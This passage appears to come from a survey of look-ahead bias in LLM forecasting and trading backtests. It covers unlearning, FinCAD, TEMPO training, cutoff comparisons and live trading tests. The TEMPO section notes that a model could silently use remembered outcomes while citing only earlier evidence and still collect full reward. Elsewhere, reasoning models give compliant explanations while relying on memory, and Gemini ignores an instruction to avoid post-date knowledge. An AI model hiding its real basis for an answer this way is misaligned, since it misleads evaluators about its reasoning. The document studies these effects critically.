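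The best test of Merchant and Levy's method uses a public benchmark for unlearning news articles. The benchmark includes a model retrained without the articles, a clean reference that backtests lack. Merchant and Levy report that their method balances forgetting against preserving the model's abilities at least as well as earlier methods. It worked well even with very simple small models that predict each word from the two before it.

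Their financial tests are further from a backtest. In one, they chose company takeovers that Gemma-3-27B had memorised and trained the small models to suppress half of them. The large model then named those deals significantly less often, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. In the other, Gemma picked airline shares. The forget model had learned from reports on 2014 to 2016 and the retain model from reports on 2022 to 2024, so the adjustment suppressed old information in favour of new. That may help correct outdated opinions, but a backtest needs the newer information suppressed.

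These results show that the method can suppress facts for which the tester has suitable training text. They don't measure how much memory inflates a trading score. The forget text would have to cover everything after the as-of date that bears on the decision, including coverage that never states the outcome, to measure that. Merchant and Levy also warn that the adjustment can be noisy when the models format their answers differently, for instance if the large model starts a list with a company's name and a small one would start with its ticker symbol.

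#### FinCAD and the memory prompt

FinCAD, by Li and colleagues, who coined the term parametric look-ahead bias, needs no auxiliary models. It runs the same model on two prompts. One contains the company, the date, a summary of recent prices and the request for a decision. The other leaves out the price data and tells the model to recall what it knows. The adjusted logits are:

(1 + α) × logits with the data − α × logits with the memory prompt

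If "buy" leads "sell" by 1.0 with the data and by 2.0 with the memory prompt, an α of 1 removes the lead. If the memory prompt gives a lead of only 0.5, the adjusted lead rises to 1.5. The formula therefore subtracts memory and also exaggerates whatever the price data add.

For each model, an automatic search finds the wording of the memory prompt that best gets it to name the direction of quarterly share price moves between 2005 and 2015. The strength α varies with the company and the date. Before each decision, the software makes the model complete a sentence about which way the share price went after that date. Li and colleagues treat constant confidence about a company as a general opinion and keep α low. If the model's confidence varies from date to date and is unusually high on this one, they treat it as a sign of memory and raise α.

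They tested the method on five famous shares, with models that could buy and sell but not bet on a fall. For Qwen2.5-14B, a starting sum of $100,000 grew to these amounts, in thousands of dollars:

| Share | 2010–2020: buy and hold | Model | Model with FinCAD | 2025: buy and hold | Model | Model with FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,379 | 1,089 | 237 | 137 | 128 | 128 |
| Microsoft | 654 | 652 | 255 | 114 | 100 | 108 |
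| Apple | 1,106 | 982 | 806 | 110 | 115 | 117 |
| Netflix | 4,075 | 2,572 | 1,491 | 105 | 101 | 101 |
| Amazon | 1,355 | 1,237 | 889 | 104 | 112 | 112 |

FinCAD lowered the final value for 2010–2020 by 45% on average and barely changed the results for 2025, which came after the model's cutoff. With Phi-4-14B, the average fall was 19% in the earlier period, and the 2025 results did not change. At first sight, FinCAD seems to have removed only memory.

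The comparison with buy-and-hold makes that reading doubtful. Without FinCAD, Qwen2.5-14B did no better than buying each share in 2010 and holding it, so its backtest contains no obvious profit from hindsight to remove. All five shares rose enormously, so anything that made the model hold cash more often would have lowered its return, whether or not it had anything to do with memory. Stronger correction also did not consistently produce a larger fall. The average α was 2.16 for Microsoft and 0.73 for Nvidia, yet Nvidia's result fell further. Subtracting an irrelevant prompt at the same strength would show how much of the fall comes merely from disturbing the model.

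For Phi-4 on these five shares, α was zero on every trading day of 2025, so the method left the output unchanged by design. The stable results for that year therefore show that the method mostly switches itself off after the cutoff, but not that it is harmless when it is on. It also does not always switch off. For two smaller companies, the 2025 results of both models changed by between 8% and 16%, up or down, although the models had nothing from that year to remember.

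Li and colleagues also measured directly how much ability the models lost, using five general benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by no more than 1.7 points in four of the five models. The fifth, DeepSeek-7B, lost 4.3 points on average and 21.3 on school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-14B's average barely changed, but this test used a fixed α of 0.81, well below the model's average of 2.16 on Microsoft.

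In a last experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether FinCAD makes old backtests a better guide to which models do well later. Across eleven models trading a fund that follows the S&P 500, FinCAD raised the rank correlation between Sharpe ratios for 2010–2020 and for 2025 from 0.78 to 0.85. Hiding names lowered it to 0.55, and a stronger instruction to ignore the future lowered it to 0.48. This test is more relevant than the fall in returns, because random damage would be unlikely to improve the ranking. However, the result is fragile, because the improvement disappears if Qwen2.5-14B is left out and a Sharpe ratio from a single year has a standard error of about 1. Li and colleagues present FinCAD as a partial remedy and say that they cannot tell how much of a change in returns comes from memory and how much from reasoning.

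#### Training a model to leave later claims out

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, use reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose its evidence by the as-of date of the decision. They argue against making the model forget, because a fact from 2021 should be excluded from a decision dated 2020 but can be used in one dated 2022. For each training case, the model writes several answers, each with a list of dated claims, some reasoning and a prediction. If any of the answers contains a claim from after the as-of date, each answer's reward depends only on how many such claims it contains (1 for none, 0.61 for one, 0.37 for two). Accuracy affects the reward only when none of the answers contains such a claim. They argue that if the reward were a simple weighted sum of accuracy and avoiding later claims, differences in accuracy would outweigh the penalty for using those claims.

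Researchers trained two Qwen models to rank shares, predict athletes' salaries and forecast court decisions. Leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Accuracy improved by 6–13% on tasks with strong evidence from before the as-of date and held steady on the others, so there is little sign that the models lost ability.

Whether the training stopped the models from using memory is much less clear. They define a leak as a written claim whose source date falls after the as-of date, and their proof that training reduces leakage concerns the number of such claims. The training cases are past events whose outcomes the models may remember. A model that silently uses a remembered outcome but cites only evidence from before the as-of date receives the full reward for both cleanliness and accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues suspected the same kind of incentive when reasoning models gave compliant explanations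 but showed stronger signs of memory.

Another problem with the share-ranking test is that its training cases come after its evaluation period. The training cases run from July 2020 to June 2024, while the evaluation covers December 2019 to June 2020. Rewarding the model for correct answers in training can therefore teach it which kinds of company did well later. The salary test trains the model on other sports and evaluates it on basketball players, which guards against memorised cases but not against later knowledge of basketball.

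Higher accuracy after training may reflect better reasoning, practice at the task or hidden recall, so the change in score cannot be used to estimate how much recall inflates accuracy. The study includes control cases whose answers became public only after February 2026, by which time both models' knowledge had ended. These cases are a better test of improvement because a model cannot answer them from memory, but there are only 26 for salaries and about 100 for each of the other tasks.

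## Comparing performance before and after the training cutoff

The most common check for look-ahead bias compares a model's score on a period that its training text covers with its score on a later period. Testers take a much better score on the earlier period as a sign that the model remembered the outcomes. The check is common because few testers can train a clean model, but anyone can look up a model's stated cutoff. It also works on closed commercial models and gives a result that is easy to understand. By Zhang and Stadie's theorem, however, testers need outside information to tell whether the difference between the scores comes from memory or legitimate knowledge, so the value of such a study depends on how well it rules out other causes.

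### Trading agents after the cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on shares in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The study compared their results from April to September 2021 with those from July to December 2024. The market returned 13.79% in the first period and 13.35% in the second, so overall market movement could not explain a difference in the agents' results.

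Every agent did much worse in the later period. The Sharpe ratio fell by 51% for QuantAgent, the least affected, and by 62% for FinCON. Total returns fell by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem). Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents were recognising patterns from the training data rather than forecasting.

The paper's introduction claims more than its results show. It describes the later returns as "a statistical zero" and says that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff. But a return that falls by 50% or even 72% is still positive. In a separate test from July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents earned more than buying and holding on all six assets. On Nvidia, it gained 59%, against 28% for holding the share. This is weak evidence of skill, since five of the six assets rose that year, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that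 the agents had nothing except memory.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used the same two half-years but fewer shares: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. The trading system was AI Hedge Fund, an open-source project in which several LLM agents analyse the shares and another combines their signals into a portfolio. It reset the portfolio weights monthly. Benhenda measured alpha, here the portfolio's return minus the return from buying all five shares at the start and holding them. This buy-and-hold benchmark returned 25.3% in 2021 and 24.8% in 2024.

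| Model or rule | Alpha in 2021 (points) | Alpha in 2024 (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3 | 4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.2 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | 2.4 | 3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | 6.0 | 7.3 | +1.3 |
| Momentum | 8.0 | 5.8 | −2.2 |
| Mean reversion | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
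| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The Pitinf models are commercial point-in-time models with a cutoff of January 2020, so their training data covers neither period. The last four rows show rules that use no LLM. Momentum buys the shares that rose most over the past three months, and mean reversion buys those that did worst. The moving-average rule holds a share only while its 50-day average price is above its 100-day average, and the random rule picks new positions at random every day.

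### Evidence that the drops come from memory

The three ordinary models lost between 15 and 22 points of alpha, while the Pitinf models, trading the same shares in the same months, lost none. A change in the market alone should have affected both groups.

Li, Zeng and colleagues also tested how well the ordinary models recalled past market data. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 a total of 2,000 questions about share prices, trends and market events between January 2022 and June 2023, and average accuracy ranged from 85% to 93% depending on the type of question. They then deliberately created a before-and-after difference by training two small open models on data about the 30 Dow Jones companies from 2020 to 2022. When tested on the first half of 2022, one model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by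 about a fifth in both. Training on the test period can therefore raise accuracy there and lower it elsewhere, which is the pattern the trading agents showed.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. They altered the agents' inputs for dates before the cutoff, such as by deleting events or replacing price histories with random ones, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. An agent that relies on memory would produce this result, but so would one that nearly always outputs "buy". Running the same test on dates after the cutoff would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

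The best evidence comes from event forecasting, where Li, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each worsened abruptly at its own cutoff. If events had become harder to predict, both models should have worsened at the same time. A model's explanations sometimes show it recalling events from before its cutoff but estimating the chances of later ones. Although Gemini 2.5 Flash was instructed to use nothing from after 1 January 2023, it answered with certainty that a new country would join NATO that year, and cited ratification votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. When asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025, after its cutoff, it used the usual rate of about one signing a month to estimate a probability of 0.67, and no country signed.

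Li, Wang and colleagues also argue that recency cannot explain DeepSeek's advantage over GPT-5.1 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, because these questions were one to three months from both models' cutoffs. But the questions came after GPT-5.1's cutoff and before DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's training text could include both the outcomes and the events that led up to them. All of this is leakage relative to the as-of date of January 2023, but the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from remembering the outcomes themselves.

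Other researchers interpret such drops the same way. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, presents GPT-5.4's results as its clearest evidence that tests without search can substantially overstate forecasting ability, because the model's training period, which ends in August 2025, overlaps heavily with the benchmark's questions. It also describes its monthly estimates as imprecise. In a working paper cited by Jia, Liang (2026) measures the break in forecast errors at the cutoff instead of a fall in trading returns. Jia lists this paper and *Profit Mirage* among the studies that have settled whether such leakage exists.

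### How market conditions can produce a drop

Random trading lost 10.3 points of alpha between Benhenda's two periods and mean reversion lost 10.8, though neither strategy has training data that it could have memorized. The moving-average rule gained 9.9 points. The benchmark's return was almost the same in both periods, but periods with equal returns can still differ greatly in which shares rose, when they rose and how far apart they moved. The random rule's loss is about half to two thirds of what the ordinary LLMs lost, so the market could account for much of their decline.

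The test is also very small. With monthly rebalancing, each model made six allocations among five shares in each period. Benhenda presents the test as a proof of concept and recommends at least 20 to 30 shares and four or more periods.

The Pitinf models are a useful comparison, but they differ from Llama and DeepSeek in more than their cutoff. Pitinf-Small came within 0.3 points of the benchmark in both periods, but so would a system that held all five shares, so its stability is weak evidence of a memory effect. Pitinf-Large beat the benchmark by 6 and 7 points, which is stronger evidence.

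DeepSeek 3.2 had the largest drop in the table, but memory may not explain it, because sources disagree about the model's training cutoff. Benhenda gives July 2024, while Li, Wang and colleagues give December 2024 or January 2025 for the experimental V3.2 release. If the later dates apply here, the training text covered nearly all of the supposedly unseen period, and memory could have helped the model in both periods. Llama 3.1 70B also lost less alpha than the 8B version, which does not fit Benhenda's argument that larger ordinary models decline more because they have memorized more.

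Even when market returns are similar, Sharpe ratios from two periods can differ because the risk-free rate or volatility has changed. Suppose a strategy earns 27% a year with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With a risk-free rate near zero, as in 2021, its ratio is 1.8. If the risk-free rate is 5%, roughly the US level in mid-2024, and the standard deviation rises to 25 points, the same return gives a ratio of 0.88. This is a 51% fall, about the same as QuantAgent's. However, interest rates and volatility cannot explain why the agents' total returns also fell.

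Chance could also explain the decline. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 2. Five agents all did worse, but they used the same model in the same market, so their results are not independent. Their developers may also have tuned prompts and rules on data from 2021, which would make the agents look better in that year even if the model had memorized nothing.

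### When performance does not fall

The same problems affect studies that find no drop. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) used language models to build share portfolios from analysts' reports and found that these performed even better after the models' cutoffs than over the full sample. The paper calls this compelling evidence that leakage does not drive its results. But a more favourable market after the cutoff could produce the same improvement even if memory had inflated the earlier returns. In Gao and colleagues' test on headlines, Llama's ratings predicted returns about twice as strongly after the cutoff as before it. A simple comparison of the two periods would have found no sign of leakage, but their own test, which compared headlines within the earlier period, found signs of it.

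The form of the questions can also hide a model's exposure to the material. Zhang and Stadie cite *Test of Time* (2026), which found no decline in performance after the cutoff on questions that an LLM had written or reworded, even though the models had been exposed to the underlying material. They suggest that rewording makes it harder for models to use what they memorized.

Training on later data may make forecasts worse. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) tested models that forecast from series of numbers instead of text, in 14 share markets. Training on data from after the forecast date changed the forecasts considerably but generally made them less accurate. This can happen when later data move a forecast too far. If a forecast made without later data is too low by e, and the later data raise it by r, the squared error changes by r² − 2er. For a forecast that is 1 point too low,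 an increase of 0.5 cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.25, but an increase of 2.5 raises it to 2.25. The paper concludes that exposure to later data breaks the rules of a backtest but does not by itself prove that the score is inflated. The models were not trained on news reports of outcomes, so the result may not apply to LLMs.

### A drop on questions no model could remember

Zhang and Stadie ran the usual before-and-after comparison in a setting where memory could not cause a drop in performance. They scored five leading models on yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench's public archive, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They split each model's questions at the median date and compared the two halves. To adjust for question difficulty, they measured performance as the crowd's Brier score minus the model's, so a higher number is better.

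Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester using the standard check would have wrongly reported leakage in all four. These differences are about as large as the 0.063 that Zhang and Stadie produced by planting 64 documents about each outcome in a model's training text.

MiniMax-M3, the exception, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all the models to that period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap depended on how much time the questions covered. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, although changes in the questions or in the crowd's accuracy may also have contributed.

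These comparisons assume that the stated cutoffs are right. Zhang and Stadie argue that a model with training data from after its stated cutoff would have kept its gap in the common period, but that holds only if the data ran into 2026. A model whose training text extended a few months past a 2024 cutoff could have memorized some of its older questions and still have had no such advantage by March 2026. Other measurements give more support to the stated cutoffs. Qian and colleagues placed the end of GPT-5's knowledge in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. Jia estimated cutoffs of February 2025 for Kimi K2.6 and June 2025 for GPT-5.5, both earlier than the ones Zhang and Stadie used. Of the four models that failed the check, only Gemini 3.1 Pro lacks this kind of support.

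### The wrong boundary

Any before-and-after comparison is less reliable when a model's effective cutoff differs from its stated one. If the model's knowledge ends earlier than the developer says, the tester counts some clean questions as contaminated, which makes any effect of memory look smaller. If it ends later, some of the questions counted as clean are contaminated.

Jia could measure an effective cutoff for 12 models, and the dates ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of these models also had an official cutoff date. The effective cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five models, the same for one, and a month later for GPT-5.4-mini. Comparing several models before and after a single calendar date therefore mixes models that can recall outcomes from the later period with models that cannot.

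Jia gives an example from a different test, in which models had to name the year of undated economic data. For the 17 months from February 2025 onwards, Claude Sonnet 5 gave 16 answers, of which 11 were right. But its memory reached October 2025, so only the last eight months were new to it, and it was right for three of those. Much of its success over the whole period may therefore have come from memory, in which case the first result overstates how well it can date unfamiliar data.

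### Looking for a jump at each model's own cutoff

A model's scores can change suddenly at its training cutoff because it has no memory of later events, but its knowledge gradually becoming out of date should not cause a sudden change. Zhang and Stadie therefore compared each model's scores in the 90 days before and after its stated cutoff, relative to two control models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both controls had a cutoff of January 2026, after all the dates tested, so their memory should not have caused a jump at those dates.

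| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump at cutoff | Smallest jump the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

A positive jump means the model did better before its cutoff. None of the four jumps was significant, and the jumps at the models' own cutoffs were no more positive overall than those at the other models' cutoffs (p = 0.53).

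The last column is 2.8 times the standard error. If the true jump were that large, the test would give a significant result about 80% of the time. The experiment with planted outcomes produced a jump of 0.052. By the same calculation, the test would detect a jump of that size about 78% of the time for GPT-5.5, but only 47% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 32% for GPT-5.4 and 26% for Kimi K2.6. The results make very heavy leakage at these cutoffs unlikely, but the test could easily have missed moderate leakage in three of the four models.

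### Matching the control model

In another test, Zhang and Stadie compared the change in each model's score with the change in a clean model's score. The main target was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with July 2025 as the dividing date, and four other models were secondary targets. They chose GPT-5 as the control before looking at the result, because its scores on later questions followed the most similar pattern over time. GPT-5's 2024 cutoff came before all the questions.

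All five targets did better on the older questions, but none had a significant positive difference once GPT-5's change was subtracted. The smallest differences that the test could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098. Qwen's developer gives only the year 2026 as its cutoff, so the questions on both sides of July 2025 may be in its training text. If memory improved Qwen's scores equally on both sides, this comparison would not detect it.

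The estimate for Qwen depended heavily on the control model, rising to 0.055 when Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, so it contained almost nothing about the background to any of the questions, whether they resolved in early 2025 or in 2026. The model's knowledge was therefore about equally outdated in both periods. Suppose Qwen's and GPT-5's scores both fall by 0.05 because their knowledge becomes less current. Subtracting one change from the other correctly gives zero. If GPT-3.5 is the control and its score does not change, the subtraction leaves the full 0.05, and the tester mistakes the effect of Qwen's less current knowledge for leakage.

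GPT-5 was not a perfect match either, because Qwen's advantage over it shrank over time in a check for parallel trends. If the advantage also shrank around July 2025, that would have raised the estimate of leakage, so it cannot explain why the test found none.

### Programming problems with known dates

Negative results would mean little if the method never detected leakage in real models, so Zhang and Stadie applied it to LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming problems, each dated by the contest where it first appeared. Solutions often circulate after a contest, so a model can have memorised them only if the contest took place before its training cutoff. They measured the share of attempts that passed all the tests.

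One study tested two older models, GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024. Later contests may be harder, so the study subtracted the change in performance among models whose cutoffs came after all the problems. After this adjustment, GPT-4o did 9.0 percentage points better on problems from the 160 days before its cutoff than on problems from the 160 days after it, and Claude did 9.5 points better. Both differences were significant (p = 0.023 and p = 0.017). Neither model showed a significant difference at any of the five other dates tested.

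This result shows that the method can find leakage when the leakage is strong and the dates are accurate, but it is less useful as a guide to the forecasting tests. Zhang and Stadie say that the best of those tests could detect an effect as large as the one on programming problems, about 0.09. The two effects are not equivalent, though, because 0.09 is a share of solved problems in the programming test and a difference in Brier scores in the forecasting test.

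### The jump in GPT-5.5

In the forecasting tests, the only significant shift at a model's own cutoff appeared when Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers with archived forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. These forecasts are a cleaner reference because the models submitted them to ForecastBench before the questions resolved, so they cannot contain remembered outcomes. GPT-5.5 answered the same questions later. At its stated cutoff in December 2025, its advantage over the earlier models dropped by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

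The earlier comparison gave only 0.034 for the same model and date. Zhang and Stadie explain that the control models in that comparison, which had cutoffs in January 2026, could recall many of the same outcomes, so subtracting their scores removed part of the effect. The archived forecasts do not have this problem. A gradual trend does not explain the jump, since adjusting for one reduced it only to 0.074.

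The estimate is based on 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. Some of the archived forecasts were also made closer to the outcome than others. When Zhang and Stadie kept only those made 10 to 75 days ahead, the jump rose to 0.108, but they chose this range after noticing the imbalance. At dates where GPT-5.5 has no cutoff, they found jumps of up to 0.048, smaller than the lower end of the main interval. A similar check on DeepSeek-V3.1 was less reassuring. It found no significant jump in December 2025, but the interval ran from −0.019 to 0.328, and there were significant jumps of 0.045 and −0.039 at two other dates without a cutoff.

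In the planted-outcome experiment, the average inflation per question was only about half the jump, so the 0.078 is also not a measure of average inflation. Zhang and Stadie therefore describe the GPT-5.5 result as a sign of contamination at the cutoff and do not convert it into a corrected score.

Jia found that GPT-5.5's recall of monthly market movements had largely disappeared after June 2025, six months before the jump. The two findings can both be right if the model's training text covered the events in ForecastBench up to a later date than it covered financial markets, but neither study tested that.

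## Live results compared with backtests

A live test rules out leakage of outcomes, because the model's weights, search results and stored notes cannot contain outcomes that have not happened yet. The tester therefore does not need a cutoff date or a control model. But if an agent does well in a backtest and badly live, the difference is not proof that the backtest leaked. The market may have changed, the backtest may have ignored trading costs, or the tester may have published the best of fifty versions.

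*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* points out that nobody can repeat a live test because each trading day happens only once. A model released next year can therefore never trade live on the days used for today's ranking. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) adds that LLMs can trade very differently from one run to the next, which makes a single live run unreliable. Many live tests also use paper trading, where the prices are current but the money is simulated. This prevents look-ahead but only roughly estimates the price a real order would get.

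### Trading agents in live markets

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) let 21 models trade 15 large US shares and, separately, ten contracts on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems they operate, in which users configure the agents.

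| Test | Dates | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, shares | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | 21 models, simulated orders | All gained, by 1.8% to 6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Same | Same | 17 lost; range −57.6% to +20.5% |
| Alpha Arena, first season | About two weeks to 3 November 2025 | 6 models | 4 lost; range −59% to +22% |
| DX Terminal Pro | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 3,505 accounts, one Qwen model, real money | 16.2% of accounts made a profit |
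| DXAP | 8 June to 26 July 2026 | Several hundred agents, mostly paper accounts | Combined loss of $217,000 |

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final Alpha Arena balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $4,126 for GPT-5. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%.

The gains on shares in LiveTradeBench are hard to interpret because its results table does not include the return from holding the 15 shares. The agents could not bet on a fall, so a rising market would have produced gains for nearly all of them. To test whether the agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues replaced each day's portfolio with an older one. On Polymarket, returns fell by about 2% as the delay grew, but a two-day delay slightly improved returns on shares. The test therefore provides little evidence that the agents' daily decisions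 about shares were useful.

DX Terminal Pro is a poor test of forecasting skill because each swap cost 2.3% in fees. Fees explain less of the loss in DXAP, where Barton and colleagues calculate that the agents would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The simulated accounts also ignored some real costs, such as the worse prices that large orders receive. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Barton's company, as the operator, had little reason to exaggerate these losses.

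Other live tests are similarly discouraging. *AlphaForgeBench* reports that even leading models lost money in DeepFund, a live test of fund management. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that general ability did not translate into trading skill in AI-Trader, a live benchmark. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that the agent's design affected results more than the choice of model. These findings describe live performance, but measuring how much a backtest overstates it also requires a backtest of the same agent.

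### Live tests of forecasters

Event forecasting suits live testing better because hundreds of questions can run at once. ForecastBench, whose archive supplied the clean control forecasts for GPT-5.5, is one such live test. Metaculus also runs tournaments for forecasting bots. After the autumn 2025 round, it surveyed 39 developers and concluded that, when everyone uses frontier models, the software around the model makes a much larger difference. A live score therefore measures the whole system, and comparing it with a backtest of the model alone would reflect both leakage and differences in software.

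The Polymarket part of LiveTradeBench also tests forecasting to some extent. A contract's price reflects the crowd's probability estimate, so an agent can expect to profit only if its own estimate is better. But several contracts were bets on what would happen by the end of 2025, and the test ended in October. The returns therefore partly measure how well the agents anticipated changes in the crowd's opinion, rather than how well they forecast the events.

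Matched backtest and live scores for one forecasting system appear to be rare, though the comparison would not need an enormous number of questions. Suppose each test contains 400 independent questions and the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. Each average Brier score then has a standard error of 0.0125, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.018, so a gap of 0.035 would be significant at the 5% level. A test of this size could detect the gap of 0.063 that Zhang and Stadie produced with 64 planted documents per question, but not the 0.01 from a single document. The tester would still have to adjust for any difference in difficulty between the old and new questions.

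### The same systems in a backtest and live

The closest match for trading is *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 methods, six of them based on LLMs, on ten large cryptocurrencies. The backtest covered 2025. Paper trading ran from 4 June to 21 September 2026, with real-money trading added for the last four weeks.

The LLM systems did worse in the backtest than in later paper trading. All six lost money on 2025 data, with losses from 9% for TradingAgents to 69% for Qwen, while Bitcoin lost 8%. The five that continued to paper trading all made money, but only Qwen beat Bitcoin's gain of 30%. Any memory these models had of 2025 did not make them profitable in the backtest. The market's rise in 2026 probably explains much of their improvement.

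A large fall in returns between a backtest and live results would not by itself be evidence of memory in an LLM agent. The eight machine-learning methods that advanced to paper trading used no LLM, yet their median return fell from 36.0% in the backtest to −9.8% in paper trading. They learned only from price and volume data for 2021 to 2023, so they could not have memorised news about the test period. The researchers had picked them for their backtest results, so some decline was likely even in an unchanged market. The return of a ninth method without an LLM, the reinforcement-learning system MacroHFT, rose from −10% to 38%.

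Yu, Zhou and colleagues also ran a backtest over the paper-trading months, so both tests covered the same market. The returns still differed by 6.25 percentage points on average. Ten of the 14 methods did better in paper trading, including Qwen, which returned 38% compared with 11% in the backtest. Fees were the same in both tests, and the gaps were almost unrelated to how long the orders took. For the LLM systems, part of the difference may come from a model giving different answers from one run to the next.

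Only one LLM system, Qwen, traded with real money. Over four weeks, it returned 6.2% in the backtest, 10.1% in paper trading and 3.7% in real trading, while Bitcoin gained 11.6%. Four weeks of results from one system cannot establish how much LLM backtests usually overstate returns.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) examined a larger sample, with 1,694 observations of investment strategies that do not use LLMs. Strategies with better backtests also had higher live returns, but most of this relationship disappeared when the study measured live returns against suitable benchmarks. Much of the return that the backtests predicted therefore came from the type of strategy, and an investor could have earned it without picking the strategy with the best backtest.

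### Shortfalls without leakage

#### Picking the best of many trials

A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. If a tester tries 50 independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, the best of them will have a backtested ratio of about 2.2 on average, but its expected live ratio is still zero. An LLM can propose and test 50 strategies overnight, which makes it much easier to pick a strategy that did well only by chance.

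In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) built a research loop to limit it. An LLM proposes trading rules, and fixed code tests them on three successive periods. A rule must pass the first two, called discovery and validation, before a person can open the third, the holdout. The software allows this only once per rule.

In one campaign, the LLM proposed a rule for trading options on QQQ, a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100. The rule was to sell an options spread on Mondays and Tuesdays, collecting a premium in exchange for covering part of any fall in the fund that day. The trade was allowed only if the premium exceeded 10% of the spread's width, the most the seller could owe.

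| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Profit per trade after costs (% of width) | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

All three periods included trading costs, so adding costs cannot explain the fall. The LLM proposed the rule but did not make the individual trades, so its memory could have influenced only the choice of rule. The remaining explanations are selection, a change in the market, and chance. Chance is a more plausible explanation than the size of the fall might lead readers to think, because the validation and holdout periods lasted only six months each, and the difference between their Sharpe ratios is about 3.1 with a standard error of about 2. Zhang was right to reject the rule because it failed a condition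 set in advance, but the fall does not measure overfitting precisely.

Statistical corrections for the number of trials do not detect leakage. Zhang cites a study by Gençay in which a strategy with planted look-ahead had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed two standard tests for overfitting. Those tests check whether a result could be due to chance, so they do not flag a strategy whose results come from information about the outcomes.

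#### Famous shares and short periods

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, in a framework called FINSABER. FinMem had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. On the same share and dates, the new runs gave 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. The market was identical, so the difference must come from the models, the settings or random variation. The original studies omitted details such as exact trading costs, so Li, Kim and colleagues had to choose their own.

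They then extended the test to as much of 2004–2024 as the data allowed. FinMem's Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 0.64, almost the same as the 0.63 from holding the share. On Netflix it was 0.29, compared with 0.62 for holding. The broadest test drew companies at random from historical index lists, including companies that later left the market. In that test, FinMem's ratio was −0.25 and FinAgent's was 0.09, compared with 0.32 for holding the shares.

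These retests remove much of the advantage of choosing famous winners, but they do not remove the effect of memory, because nearly all the test years came before the models' training cutoffs. Testing on randomly chosen companies also reduces that effect, since models recall the prices of small companies less accurately. FINSABER therefore shows that the published advantages were fragile, but not how much of the decline comes from removing survivorship bias.

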